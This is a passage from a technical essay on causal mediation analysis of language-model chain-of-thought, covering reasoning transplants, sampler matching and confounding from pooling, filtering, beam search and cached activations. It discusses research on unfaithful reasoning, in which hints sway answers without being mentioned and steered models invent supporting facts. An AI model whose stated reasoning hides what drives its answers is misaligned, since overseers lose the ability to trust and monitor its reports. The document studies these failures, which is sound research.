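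The example is elaborate, but it needs only one factor that affects the mediator under one setting and the outcome under the other. Andrews and Didelez construct a similar case about knee replacement, with walking speed as the mediator and quality of life as the outcome. They imagine a gene that slows walking only in people who keep their own knee and worsens scarring only in people who have the operation. They conclude that researchers need to know the mechanism well enough to rule out such a factor if they want to defend the assumption. Researchers also need to check for variables that the cause affects and that in turn affect both the mediator and the outcome, but this check alone is not enough.

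Andrews and Didelez also simulated 327,680 versions of the knee example to see how much a violation matters. With a yes-or-no outcome and parameters they considered plausible, the error in the natural direct effect stayed within about 0.04. But some of the effects were small too, and the relative error reached almost 70 percent in the worst case.

Without the assumption, the data still limit the effect to a range. Suppose the numbers in the worked example described patients instead of a model. Without treatment, 80 percent would have mediator value A, and with treatment and mediator A, 25 percent of all patients would have outcome B. Between 5 and 25 percent of patients must then belong to both groups. By the same reasoning, between 15 and 20 percent would have mediator B without treatment and outcome B with treatment and mediator B. So the figure of 0.39 could be anything from 0.20 to 0.45,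 and the natural direct effect anything from 0 to 0.25.

Robins and colleagues prove that no narrower range follows from the data alone. In the knee simulation with the relative error of almost 70 percent, the range ran from −0.42 to 0.57, so the effect could be positive or negative. Other assumptions can replace cross-world independence. Robins and Greenland showed that the effect is identifiable if the cause's direct contribution to each person's outcome is the same at every level of the mediator, but in the worked example this contribution differs, at 0.20 and 0.15. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) studies when a natural effect is a mixture of ordinary controlled averages, one for each level of a susceptibility marker that people have before treatment.

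### Drawing the mediator at random

Another response is to change the definition of the effect. The investigator gives each person a mediator value drawn at random from the distribution among people with the same background characteristics, instead of the value that person would have had under setting 0. Statisticians call the resulting effects interventional effects. *A First Course in Causal Inference* points out that the same formulas hold under a changed definition without requiring cross-world independence, so the estimate would still be 0.19, but it would mean something different.

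In 2017, Vansteelandt and Daniel developed interventional effects for several mediators at once. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) adapted this method in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* to train neural networks whose outputs depend on human-readable concepts, such as "climb" or "dive" for an aircraft controller. During training, they replaced the vector for an absent concept with one drawn from a learned distribution and penalised the network if its output changed.

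Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, objects that these quantities can be nonzero when there is no mediation. He argues that an indirect effect should be zero whenever the cause changes nobody's outcome by changing their mediator. In his counterexample, the cause changes the mediator only in one group of people, and the mediator affects the outcome only in the other group. Because mediator values are drawn at random from both groups combined, the interventional indirect effect can come arbitrarily close to 1/4.

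VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen had already argued that such a complete lack of overlap would be extremely unusual. Miles answers that researchers must then state the assumption that some overlap exists, and that even under this assumption the interventional effect can have the wrong sign. His criticism does not apply when cross-world independence and the other usual assumptions hold, because the interventional and natural effects are then equal. He also grants that interventional effects have a clear meaning as a comparison of two policies that assign mediator values at random.

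For a single question, the two definitions give the same average if the sampler's draws for the answer are independent of those for the reasoning. Runs on question 0 differ only in these draws, so reasoning from one run can replace reasoning from another without changing the average.

Miles's problem also arises when an analyst pools questions. Suppose that on half the questions in a test, the hint changes the reasoning from favouring A to favouring B, but the model's answer doesn't depend on its reasoning. On the other half, the answer follows the reasoning, but the hint never changes the reasoning. The hint therefore has no indirect effect through the reasoning on any question. But an analyst who recorded only which option each piece of reasoning favoured, and shuffled these records across questions, would find an indirect effect of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Using the reasoning produced for each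 question avoids this error.

### Splitting the cause in two

Robins and colleagues noticed that Pearl's own stories about natural effects change the cause and don't intervene on the mediator. In their version, the change is to remove the nicotine from cigarettes. Suppose nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and the other substances in smoke cause them only in other ways. Someone who smokes nicotine-free cigarettes would then have the blood pressure of a non-smoker and the remaining risks of a smoker. This is the outcome the nested counterfactual describes, and a person could actually bring it about by smoking these cigarettes.

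Effects defined by splitting a cause this way are called separable effects. Existing trial data contain only people exposed to both components or neither. If the assumptions about nicotine are right and nothing else confounds blood pressure and heart attacks, the mediation formula predicts the heart attack rate for nicotine-free cigarettes from those data. Once the cigarettes are on sale, a trial can test the prediction. Didelez and others have since extended the approach to survival analysis.

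Using separable effects requires finding a real way to split the cause. An analyst can always write down two variables that equal the original cause, but as Robins and colleagues point out, nobody can run the trial without knowing what substance to remove. *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect* (2025) argues that separable effects also stop measuring mediation when the cause affects another variable that influences both mediator and outcome, because the separable indirect effect then misses part of the indirect route.

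### One copy of the question for reasoning, another for answering

A language model allows this split literally. The experimenter gives it one copy of the question to read while it reasons and another to read while it answers. Write x_C for the reasoning copy and x_Y for the answering copy:

C = f(x_C, U_C)

Y = g(x_Y, C, U_Y)

In ordinary use the two copies are identical, just as an ordinary cigarette contains both nicotine and everything else. In a transplant, the experimenter separates them by running the model on x_C, stopping it when the reasoning ends, putting the reasoning after x_Y, and letting the model answer. Averaging over many transplants can measure the 0.39 directly, without assuming cross-world independence.

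The order of the steps also guarantees two conditions that Robins and colleagues have to argue for in the nicotine example. The answering copy of the question can't affect the reasoning, because the model finishes the reasoning before it reads that copy. The reasoning copy can affect the answer only through the text of the reasoning, because the experimenter carries over nothing else. The model recomputes its internal activations for that text after reading x_Y, so the mediator is the text alone.

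Robins and colleagues also mention that a trial of separate components can include arms in which both components take the same value, to check whether these reproduce the original treatment. Experimenters could run the same check on a language model by cutting out the reasoning and putting it back after the *same* question. The probability of answering B should remain 0.20 without the hint and 0.74 with it. If it doesn't, the transplant procedure itself is changing the answers.

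### Averages and single runs

Averages of 0.39 with the hint and 0.20 without it don't show how many individual answers the hint would change. At least 19 percent of runs must change to produce the difference. But the averages would be the same if 59 percent changed, with the 20 percent that answer B without the hint switching to A and a different 39 percent switching to B. Vancak and Sjölander (2025), in *Definition, Identification, and Estimation*, make the corresponding point about patients, that an average benefit equals the proportion who benefit only if the treatment harms nobody.

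Using the same reasoning in both runs narrows the range. With A-reasoning, the model answers B with probability 0.05 without the hint and 0.25 with it, so the answer changes in between 20 and 30 percent of these runs. With B-reasoning, the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.95, and the answer changes in between 15 and 25 percent. Weighting these ranges by 0.8 and 0.2 gives an overall range of 19 to 29 percent. If the sampler draws each answer independently, about 27 percent of answers change. The remaining uncertainty is about what it would mean for the sampler to make the *same* draw from different probabilities.

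Gumbel-max matching is one answer. For each token, the sampler adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of the token's probability, then picks the token with the highest total. This selects tokens with the probabilities the model assigned. When the experimenter reuses the random numbers under a changed question, a different token can be picked only if its probability has risen relative to the originally picked token's, a property called counterfactual stability. In the worked example, the hint raises the probability of B whatever the reasoning, so a run that answered B without the hint never switches to A. Exactly 19 percent of runs change, the smallest possible share. With more than two possible answers, Gumbel-max doesn't always reach the minimum.

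Chatzi and colleagues used matched draws to measure direct effects in single runs. They had Llama 3 8B-Instruct invent census records for 114 people, then changed a person's sex and regenerated the income. To measure the direct effect, they kept every other attribute before income as the model first wrote it. To measure the total effect, they also let the model rewrite the attributes between sex and income. On both measures, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when their sex was changed to female, and most women's stayed the same or rose when theirs was changed to male. Comparing the median incomes in the original records would not have shown this, because the medians were the same for both sexes.

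Replaying a run takes more care when the reasoning changes as well. Chatzi and colleagues tie each set of random numbers to a position in the output. The reasoning for question 1 is seldom the same length as the reasoning for question 0, so the answer would fall at a different position and receive different numbers. To use the same random numbers for both answers, an experimenter needs to store them separately from the numbers for the reasoning.

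Researchers don't agree that Gumbel-max is the right way to match runs. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* defends it by precedent. In 1927 Thurstone modelled a choice as a comparison of scores with random noise added, and in such a model the noise must follow the Gumbel distribution to reproduce a language model's probabilities. But the paper grants that there are other natural ways to model the sampler. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that the method always raises the probability of the token drawn in the original run, and Chatzi and colleagues cite an argument by Haugh and Singal that this preference must be justified separately for each application.

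In medicine, a disagreement of this kind might never be settled, but here people can settle it by reading the sampler's code. If a deployed model samples by Gumbel-max, the share of 0.19 is a fact about that system. Otherwise, it describes a sampler that the experimenter made up.

Greedy decoding (sampling at temperature zero) removes the ambiguity because there are no random draws to match. C(x₀) is then a single text and Y(x₁, C(x₀)) a single answer, so the experimenter can observe directly whether the answer to each question changes. Cross-world independence also holds trivially, because a constant is independent of everything.

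However, greedy decoding can change the effects. Suppose that in the worked example it always produces the more common kind of reasoning and the more probable answer. The model then argues for A and answers A without the hint, and argues for B and answers B with it. Given the hint and reasoning for A, it still answers A, because the probability of B is only 0.25. The natural direct effect falls from 0.19 to 0, and the natural indirect effect rises from 0.375 to 1. An experimenter who tested the model only at temperature zero would conclude that the hint works entirely through the reasoning, although at ordinary temperatures the hint would still make B 19 percentage points more likely if the reasoning stayed as it was without the hint.

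## Whether the identification assumptions hold when the model writes its own reasoning

In a study of people, the mediation formula used to calculate the figure of 0.39 gives a causal effect only under several assumptions, the most disputed being cross-world independence. A language model running on the experimenter's own computer satisfies nearly all of them because of how it generates text, but experimenters can still violate them by how they pool, filter or select the runs.

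### Sequential ignorability and the mediation formula

Randomising the cause but not the mediator can leave the mediator's effect confounded, as a study of political attitudes shows. *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, 2010) describes an experiment in which 136 students watched one of two newscasts about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One presented the rally as a free speech issue and the other as a threat to public order. The researchers wanted to know whether the second newscast made students less tolerant of the Klan by making them care more about public order. They could randomly assign the newscasts, but not how much students cared about public order. Conservative students may both care more about public order and be more sympathetic to the Klan, whichever newscast they watch, and this would distort any comparison between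 students with different levels of concern for public order.

Imai and colleagues call the assumption that excludes such distortions sequential ignorability. If X is the question that a run actually receives, the assumption has two parts:

{Y(x′, c), C(x)} is independent of X

Y(x′, c) is independent of C(x) among runs with X = x

Both parts of the assumption must hold for every reasoning c and every pair of questions x and x′. Because x and x′ may differ, the second part includes cross-world independence. Investigators may apply the assumption within groups that share a characteristic set before the cause, such as age, but not within groups defined by something the cause has changed. The definition also requires positivity, which means that every mediator value has some chance of occurring under every setting of the cause.

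Chatton, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026), in *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?*, derive the mediation formula one assumption at a time. For the answer to question 1 with the reasoning for question 0, the derivation runs as follows:

1. E[Y(x₁, C(x₀))] = Σ E[Y(x₁, C(x₀)) | C(x₀) = c] · P(C(x₀) = c). This splits an average into cases and assumes nothing.
2. = Σ E[Y(x₁, c) | C(x₀) = c] · P(C(x₀) = c), by consistency: if the reasoning would have been c, then setting it to c changes nothing.
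3. = Σ E[Y(x₁, c)] · P(C(x₀) = c), by cross-world independence.
4. = Σ E[Y(x₁, c) | X = x₁] · P(C(x₀) = c | X = x₀), because the question is independent of how the model would respond (the first part of sequential ignorability).
5. = Σ E[Y(x₁, c) | X = x₁, C = c] · P(C(x₀) = c | X = x₀), because the reasoning is as good as random among runs on question 1 (the second part, with x and x′ both equal to x₁). This step also needs positivity, since an average over runs on question 1 with reasoning c is undefined if there are no such runs.
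6. = Σ E[Y | x₁, c] · P(c | x₀), by consistency again, now between potential and recorded values.

The last line contains only quantities that an analyst can estimate from logged runs. An experimenter who can place any text after any question can stop at line 3, because they can measure both of its factors. The assumptions behind lines 4 to 6 therefore matter only to someone working from logged runs.

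### What ordinary sampling guarantees

When an experimenter runs an open-weights model with ordinary token-by-token sampling, the first part of sequential ignorability holds because the experimenter sets the question and the sampler's random draws don't depend on the question.

The second part holds because the draws for the answer are independent of the draws for the reasoning, just as the error terms in Pearl's models are independent of each other. This argument rests on how sampling works rather than on a published proof about chain-of-thought. For a given question, a random number generator determines which reasoning the model writes, so nothing here corresponds to the villagers' willingness to accept care in the ivermectin example.

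The closest published result is for a different kind of network, one that turns its input into concept vectors and computes its output from those vectors alone. Rountree and colleagues prove that what they call mediator-outcome ignorability holds "by construction" in such a network. Each stage may include random noise, but the noise in the last stage must be independent of everything before it. Once the concept vectors are fixed, the output can vary only with that noise, so it is independent of the vectors the network would have produced.

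The same argument applies to a language model, with the question as an additional fixed input. Rountree and colleagues attribute their result to the absence of any path from input to output that bypasses the concepts, which also forces the direct effect to be zero. A language model has such a path, but it does not undermine identification as long as it starts from the question, because the experimenter knows the question and holds it fixed. An earlier *random* step would undermine identification if it affected both the mediator and the outcome by separate routes. In ordinary sampling, the draws made during the reasoning affect the answer only through the tokens they select, although the hidden state computed at those tokens needs a closer look.

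The proof also requires the randomness that produces the counterfactual mediator to be independent of the noise in the output. Experimenters can violate the equivalent condition by accident. For example, a script might reset the seed, the number that fixes a program's sequence of random draws, to the same value before the reasoning and again before the answer. Suppose that in the worked example a single random number between 0 and 1 decided both steps. The model argues for B if the number is below 0.2, then answers B if the same number is below 0.25 (after A-reasoning) or 0.95 (after B-reasoning). The average for question 1 with the reasoning for question 0 would be 0.25 instead of 0.39, and the direct effect would be 0.05 instead of 0.19. Reusing draws would distort the estimate less with real text, because hundreds of draws go into the reasoning, but using a different seed for the answer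 avoids the problem.

The remaining assumption, consistency, holds if the pasted text consists of the same tokens as the original and the network computes its probabilities from those tokens alone.

The experimenter can estimate the formula without summing over every possible text. When a mediator has too many values to tabulate, Imai and colleagues recommend fitting one statistical model to the mediator and another to the outcome, then drawing mediator values from the first and averaging the predictions of the second. A transplant follows the same procedure but uses the language model in place of both fitted models, so there is no risk of fitting the wrong model. In the worked example, 1,000 transplants with one sampled answer each would estimate the 0.39 with a standard error of about 0.015. If the answer is a single token, the experimenter can read its probability from the network instead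 of sampling it, which reduces the standard error to about 0.009.

### Pooling different questions

All this applies to one question at a time, but analysts usually want a result for a whole test. The assumptions can fail when they pool runs from different questions, because difficulty affects both the reasoning and the answer, just as ideology affected both attitudes in the newscast study.

Suppose a model ignores its reasoning when it answers, and half the questions are easy and half are hard. On each easy question, 90 percent of runs contain sound reasoning and 90 percent end in the right answer. On each hard question, both figures are 30 percent. Within any one question, sound reasoning doesn't make a right answer more likely. But when the runs from all questions are pooled, the answer is right 75 percent of the time after sound reasoning and 37.5 percent of the time after unsound reasoning.

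If we add a hint that reduces the rate of sound reasoning by 20 percentage points on every question but doesn't change the answers, its indirect effect is zero. But the mediation formula applied to the pooled runs gives an indirect effect of −0.2 × 0.375 = −0.075.

Pooling runs from different questions can even reverse the sign of an effect. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a treatment that seems to help patients when young and old are analysed together, although it harms both age groups. Applying the formula to each question separately and then averaging the results avoids the problem. Sequential ignorability permits this because which question is asked is settled before the model writes anything. Transplants between two versions of the same question already keep the comparison within one question. A benchmark log with only one run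 per question can't be corrected this way, because it has no two runs on the same question to compare. Logs that mix models or temperatures need to be separated and averaged in the same way.

### Keeping only some of the runs

Studies of hints often discard runs based on what happened after the model read the question. Zaman and Srivastava describe a common test that scores only the examples where the model switched to the hinted option, and counts the reasoning as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the hint. They then study the examples counted as unfaithful. They mainly want to find out whether reasoning that omits the hint can still carry its influence, and finding some such cases is enough to show that it can. But the selected runs don't show how much of a hint's effect goes through the reasoning in general.

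In the worked example, the model argues for B in 70 percent of all runs on question 1, but in 0.7 × 0.95 / 0.74, or about 90 percent, of the runs that end in answer B. An experimenter who transplants reasoning only from those runs into question 0 will get answer B with probability 0.72 instead of 0.575, and report an indirect effect of 0.52 instead of 0.375. Sampling fresh answers doesn't help, because keeping only the runs that end in B has already changed the mix of reasoning. This selection also makes the draws for the reasoning and the answer dependent, since a run that argues for A is kept only if the model answers B anyway, while most runs that argue for B are kept.

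Filtering by whether the reasoning mentions the hint can bias the result in the opposite direction. Suppose 100 runs on question 1 include 30 that argue for A and never mention the hint, 50 that argue for B and mention it, and 20 that argue for B without mentioning it. Only 40 percent of the 50 runs that omit the hint argue for B. Transplanting their reasoning gives an indirect effect of 0.15. If the experimenter applies both filters, and mentioning the hint makes no difference to the answer, the estimate is 0.39. This is close to the true 0.375 only because the two errors cancel with these numbers.

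Selection can also operate on whole questions. Zaman and Srivastava used greedy decoding for their main tests, so each example either switched to the hinted answer or didn't, and they kept only those that did. For a measure based on repeated sampling, they drew 128 samples per example and excluded any example on which fewer than 32 samples switched, which removes the examples on which the hint has a weak effect.

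Another of their tests changes the model's weights so that it unlearns one step of its reasoning, then checks whether the answer it gives *without* reasoning changes. They could apply this test only where the model gave the hinted answer both with and without reasoning, so it excludes cases in which a hint needs the reasoning to work.

An experimenter who wants to estimate the effect across all runs has to include every run in the analysis. Splitting the results by topic or type of hint is harmless, because both are fixed before the model starts to write.

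### Choosing among several samples

Some systems filter their own runs. They may generate several complete runs, score the answers and return only the best run, or take a vote among the answers and show the reasoning from a run that agreed with the majority. The reasoning the user sees then depends partly on the answer that followed it.

Suppose a system runs question 0 twice and returns a run that answered B if there is one. Each run behaves as in the worked example, so the model answers B 5 percent of the time after A-reasoning and 80 percent of the time after B-reasoning. Among the returned runs, these rates rise to 10.6 and 90 percent.

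These figures don't describe the system's response to inserted reasoning either. If the experimenter pasted in A-reasoning and had the system draw two answers and return B if either was B, it would return B with probability 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. With B-reasoning, the probability would be 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. The logged averages therefore differ from what an intervention would produce, which sequential ignorability rules out. Putting logged reasoning back after the same question would reveal the problem, because the new answers would differ from the logged ones.

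Beam search causes a similar problem without scoring answers. It extends several partial texts in parallel and keeps those with the highest total probability. Suppose the model gives A-reasoning a probability of 0.55 and B-reasoning 0.45. After A-reasoning, the two answers are equally likely, while after B-reasoning, answer B has probability 0.9. The most probable complete text with A-reasoning has probability 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.275, and the most probable with B-reasoning has 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405. A beam search that keeps two texts therefore returns B-reasoning, although A-reasoning was more probable before the answer was added.

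If a change to the question lowered that 0.9 to 0.5 and affected nothing else, the second product would fall to 0.225 and the search would return A-reasoning. The reasoning would change even though the new question affected only the answering step. In the causal graph, this amounts to an arrow from the answer back to the reasoning, so the equation C = f(x, U_C) no longer describes the system.

Choosing among pieces of reasoning harms identification only when the choice is made after the answer exists. If a system writes five pieces of reasoning, picks one by its quality and then starts to answer, the selection only makes f more complicated. Training that rewards reasoning for leading to correct answers is also harmless, because that selection ends before the experiment starts and its results are part of the frozen weights.

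### Reasoning that the other question would almost never produce

Line 5 of the derivation needs a weaker condition than the positivity condition in the definition. We can estimate the answer to question 1 with the reasoning for question 0 only if each text that occurs under question 0 is also possible under question 1, but the reverse isn't necessary. Chatton and colleagues point out that one of the two mixed averages can therefore be estimable when the other isn't.

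Chatton and colleagues used data on 6,224 students to ask whether religious involvement mediates the effect of childhood exposure to violence on violence in dating. Among students aged 45 or over whose fathers had little education, 18 percent of those without childhood exposure reported no religious involvement. None of the 16 exposed students in the same group did, so the data cannot show how exposed students of this kind would behave without religious involvement. The researchers found several such gaps for one mixed average and none for the other, so they preferred the split into direct and indirect effects that uses the average without gaps. In a simulation with a deliberate gap, the estimate of the affected average was 3.1 percent too low with both 1,000 and 10,000 people. The estimate of the other average was also off by slightly more than 1 percent, which they attributed to a badly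 fitting model of the mediator.

Hints produce the same asymmetry. Under question 1, which includes the hint, the model may write "the professor suggests B", which it would hardly ever write under question 0, which mentions no professor. But it may well write reasoning that makes no use of a hint under either question. Logged runs might then let us estimate the natural direct effect, which requires pairing question 1 with the reasoning for question 0, but not the natural indirect effect, which requires pairing question 0 with the reasoning for question 1.

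For whole texts, even the easier direction is nearly hopeless. In principle the network gives every token some probability, so a text is strictly impossible only if top-k or top-p sampling removes one of its tokens. But small differences in token probability multiply over the length of a text. If each token of a 500-token text is 5 percent less probable under question 1 than under question 0, the whole text is less probable by a factor of more than 100 billion.

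This makes it impractical to avoid transplants by reweighting the runs on question 1. The estimator that Bo and Hu use includes the ratio of the mediator's probabilities under the two settings, and with open weights an analyst can calculate that ratio exactly. In the worked example, one would weight each A-reasoning run on question 1 by 0.8 / 0.3 and each B-reasoning run by 0.2 / 0.7. The weighted average of the answers is then 0.2 + 0.19 = 0.39, the correct value. With real text, however, nearly all the weight belongs to texts that never appear among the runs on question 1, and no practical number of runs would include enough of them.

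*CausalPrune* (2026), a method for discarding image tokens in vision-language models, uses a hidden state as the mediator. It states that the mediation formula needs only observational data and so can be computed "from the model's forward pass without any interventions". This seems too strong. With the rest of the input fixed and no random sampling, a network produces exactly one hidden state for each value of a token. No ordinary pass combines the changed token with the old hidden state, so inserting the old state requires an intervention. Greedy decoding creates the same problem for written reasoning, because the logs contain no run that pairs one question with the other's reasoning unless both questions happen to yield the same text.

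Research on human conversations with chatbots faces a related difficulty. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) considers an experiment that randomly assigns people to a civil or an uncivil chatbot. Estimating the effect of one message requires comparing conversations that were the same up to that point. But even if the formal assumptions hold, there are so many possible histories that each one may be effectively unique in the data.

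Analysts can restore positivity by sorting texts into a few classes, as the worked example does with A-reasoning and B-reasoning. But texts in the same class may differ between the questions. Suppose the model's arguments for A are always tentative under question 0 and always very firm under question 1, because the hint eliminates weaker ones. With the hint present, tentative arguments lead to answer B in 25 percent of runs and firm ones in 10 percent. The logs for question 1 contain only the firm arguments, so the formula gives 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.27 instead of 0.39, and the estimated direct effect is 0.07 instead of 0.19.

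*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) presents a method in which a controller chooses the type of each reasoning step. As future work, it proposes having the controller choose those types at random to avoid assuming sequential ignorability. Randomizing the types would show the effect of steps that the experimenter assigns, but natural effects depend on the steps the model would have taken by itself.

Transplants avoid the positivity problem because the network can calculate the probability of each answer even if the model would write the inserted text only once in a trillion runs. They therefore give the average in line 3 without extrapolation. The model may handle such improbable text differently from its own, which would affect what the average means but not whether it can be calculated.

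### Closed services

Transplants require access to the reasoning and the ability to insert it, and companies that sell access to a model don't have to offer either. If a service hides the reasoning entirely, a customer can still change the question and measure the total effect on the answer, but can't divide that effect into direct and indirect parts using the final answers alone.

A service might show the model's full reasoning but not let customers insert reasoning. Customers would then have only logged runs, with all the problems of positivity. Quoting the reasoning in the question is not equivalent to inserting it, because quoting changes the question and the model may write new reasoning before it answers.

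Summaries are more misleading because they look like the mediator. Suppose a service summarises the reasoning in the worked example and, in a random 20 percent of runs, misreports which option it favoured. An analyst who treats the summaries as the reasoning and applies the mediation formula will find an indirect effect of 0.10 instead of the true 0.375, and a direct effect of 0.43 instead of the true 0.19. The reasoning influences the answer as much as before, but because the summaries are sometimes wrong, the formula counts part of that influence as direct. An analyst could easily mistake the low indirect effect for evidence that the model doesn't use its reasoning.

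Customers also can't check how the service generates text. If it sends requests to different versions of a model without telling customers, the version affects both the reasoning and the answer, as difficulty does in a pooled test. Customers can't then separate the runs by version. A service that generates several runs and returns one would have the selection problem described above, and customers who can't reinsert the reasoning can't test for it.

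## Hidden state shared by the reasoning and the answer

At every token, a language model computes internal activations that depend on the question, affect what it writes next and remain available when it answers. This hidden state resembles a confounder of the reasoning and the answer that is itself changed by the question. In a study of people, such a confounder can make natural effects impossible to calculate. In a language model, the hidden state doesn't prevent the calculation when the mediator is the complete written text, but it can when the mediator is something else.

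### The key-value cache

To compute its next token, a model uses a mechanism called attention. Each layer produces a query vector, compares it with the key vector at every earlier token, and draws in more of a token's value vector the better its key matches the query. Keys and values don't change once computed, so programs store them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. The model needs the keys and values of all previous tokens for every new token it generates, as *Hold Onto That Thought* (2025) describes.

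In the lowest layer, a token's key and value depend only on the token and its position. In higher layers they also depend on the text before it, because the layers below have added information from earlier tokens. The word "therefore" in a piece of reasoning has different keys and values in these layers if the question includes a hint, even if every word of the reasoning is the same. So a hint can affect the answer in two ways without changing the words of the reasoning. The answer tokens can attend to the hint itself, or to reasoning tokens whose activations contain information about the hint.

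The cache has room for much more information than the text. *KV-PRM* (2026), which presents a method for scoring reasoning from the cache, derives a lower bound on the difference, assuming that networks represent concepts as directions in their activations. Per token, the cache can hold more information than the text by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the width of the hidden state divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. With a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, that ratio is about 240 (in base 2), but the bound leaves out a constant, so the figure is only a rough guide. The bound also compares the cache with the reasoning text alone, whereas the question and the text together determine everything in the cache, since the network computes it from them.

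### Confounders that the cause changes

The worry is that the natural direct effect requires the hidden state to be in two conditions at once. It must be as it was under question 0 when it produces the reasoning, and as it would be under question 1 when it produces the answer.

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call a variable in this position a recanting witness, because it behaves as though the cause had one value along one path and a different value along another. In their example, the AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and pneumonia and antibiotics both affect survival. Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. Pneumonia would need to have its value without AZT when it determines the antibiotics, but its value with AZT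 when it affects survival directly. In general, even experiments on every variable can't identify this effect.

The same question about painkillers does have an answer. AZT also causes headaches, for which patients take painkillers, but in this example headaches affect survival only through the painkillers, so no variable has to behave in two ways.

The proof uses two imaginary models that give the same results in every experiment. In both, a hidden variable is on in two thirds of cases under setting 0 and in one third under setting 1. In one model, the variable switches in every case when the setting changes. In the other, it is always on in a third of cases, always off in a third, and on only under setting 0 in the remaining third. In both models, the mediator copies the hidden variable, and the outcome occurs if either is on. If both are off, a coin toss determines the outcome.

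Now suppose the mediator takes the value it would have under one setting and the hidden variable takes the value it would have under the other. In the model where every case switches, one of the two is always on, so the outcome is certain. In the other model, both are off in a third of cases and the outcome occurs in half of those, so its probability is 5/6. No experiment could show whether the probability is 1 or 5/6. Avin and colleagues prove that the same failure occurs in general when a graph contains a recanting witness, although it need not occur in particular kinds of model, such as linear ones.

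### Why the hidden state doesn't confound the text

The two imaginary models differ only in which cases are on under both settings. This difference is possible because the hidden variable has a random input of its own. A language model's hidden state doesn't have one. With the weights fixed, it is a function of the question and the tokens so far:

H = h(x, c)

Substituting h(x, c) for the hidden state in the rule for the answer gives the function g from the original causal graph, which depends only on the question, the text and the sampler's draws for the answer. When the reasoning c from question 0 is placed after question 1, the network computes h(x₁, c), whatever its hidden state was when it wrote c. The experimenter therefore does not need to know how the hidden states under the two questions are related within a run.

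It also follows that two runs on the same question have the same hidden state until the sampler picks different tokens. If the model argues for B and answers B in one run but favours A in another, the difference must have started with a token, not with the hidden state. Any effect the hint has through the hidden state while the text stays the same is part of the direct effect, so the controlled direct effects of 0.20 and 0.15 in the worked example already include it.

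A random factor inside the network would reintroduce confounding if it persisted from the reasoning to the answer. Dropout, for example, switches off a random set of units, normally only during training. If a program chose one such set for each run and kept it for both steps, that set would be a hidden variable of the kind in the proof. Rounding errors can also vary between runs on some hardware, but they would cause confounding only if they affected the reasoning and the answer in related ways.

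A more realistic danger arises when a program deletes part of the text but keeps activations that depend on it. In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models to write their reasoning in blocks and summarise each block. Once a summary is complete, the program removes the block from the cache but keeps the summary's keys and values, which the model computed while it could still attend to the block. In the training data, a block averages about 1,150 tokens and a summary about 194.

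If an analyst treats only the summaries as the mediator, the deleted blocks are a recanting witness. The question changes them, and they affect both the text of the summaries and, through the retained activations, the answer. Because their wording also depends on random draws, the natural effects through the summaries are not identified in general. Counting the deleted blocks as part of the mediator solves the problem if someone has saved them.

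Kontonis and colleagues also measured how much the retained activations matter. They kept the text of the summaries but recomputed the keys and values without the blocks, and accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell by 15 percentage points. Some of the fall may be due to unfamiliar activations, since the model had learned to use ones computed when it could still attend to the blocks. The experiment removed earlier reasoning instead of changing the question, so it doesn't estimate a direct effect of the question. But it shows that the same text can lead to quite different accuracy depending on what the model could attend to when it computed the activations.

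### A common cause called "actual reasoning"

Informal discussions of chain-of-thought sometimes use a diagram in which the model's "actual reasoning" causes both the text and the answer, with no arrow between them. This diagram might apply to an easy question that the model can answer without writing anything down. The text could then accurately describe how the model reached its answer without influencing that answer.

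If the model does its actual reasoning in its activations before it starts to write, that reasoning is a function of the question. The diagram then reduces to one where the question affects the text and the answer separately, and a transplant would correctly show a natural indirect effect of zero. This common cause therefore doesn't prevent mediation analysis, because it is one of the things the analysis can find.

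Some evidence suggests that models form an answer before they start reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, studied five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four yes-or-no tasks. They recorded each model's activations at the last token before the reasoning, then took the average for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and subtracted the average for those it answered "no". They then scored new questions by how closely their activations matched this difference.

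Success was the probability that a question the model would answer "yes" scored higher than one it would answer "no", so guessing gives 0.5. This probability was above 0.98 for every model on spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, and between 0.81 and 0.96 on sports. On logical deduction, where reasoning improved accuracy the most, it was only 0.69 to 0.88.

An answer that is predictable before the reasoning can still depend on the reasoning. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, no more than 20 percent of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they inserted reasoning for the wrong answer, every model changed more than half of its answers to the anachronism questions, even though those answers were almost perfectly predictable before the reasoning.

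They also added the "yes" or "no" direction to the activations at every token the model wrote. This changed answers more often than an equally large push in an unrelated direction. In some runs the model made up facts to support the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In others its stated facts were true but its answer didn't follow from them, which suggests that the push affected the answer directly rather than through the text. But the push continued throughout the reasoning and the answer, so the rate of changed answers combines the effects of both routes. Pushing only during the reasoning and having the model re-read the text without the push would isolate the route through the text.

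### When the mediator is the thought behind the text

Researchers may want to measure how much of the question's effect passes through the model's internal reasoning, whether or not the text expresses it. The mediator would then be some feature of the activations, and the argument above would no longer apply. The text affects that feature and can also affect the answer directly. Since the wording is partly random and changes with the question, the text becomes a recanting witness.

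Suppose the thought at the end of the reasoning always favours the option the text argues for, and the model answers B if either favours B. As in the worked example, the text argues for B in 20 percent of runs without the hint and 70 percent with it. How often would the model answer B if it had the text it would write with the hint and the thought it would have without the hint?

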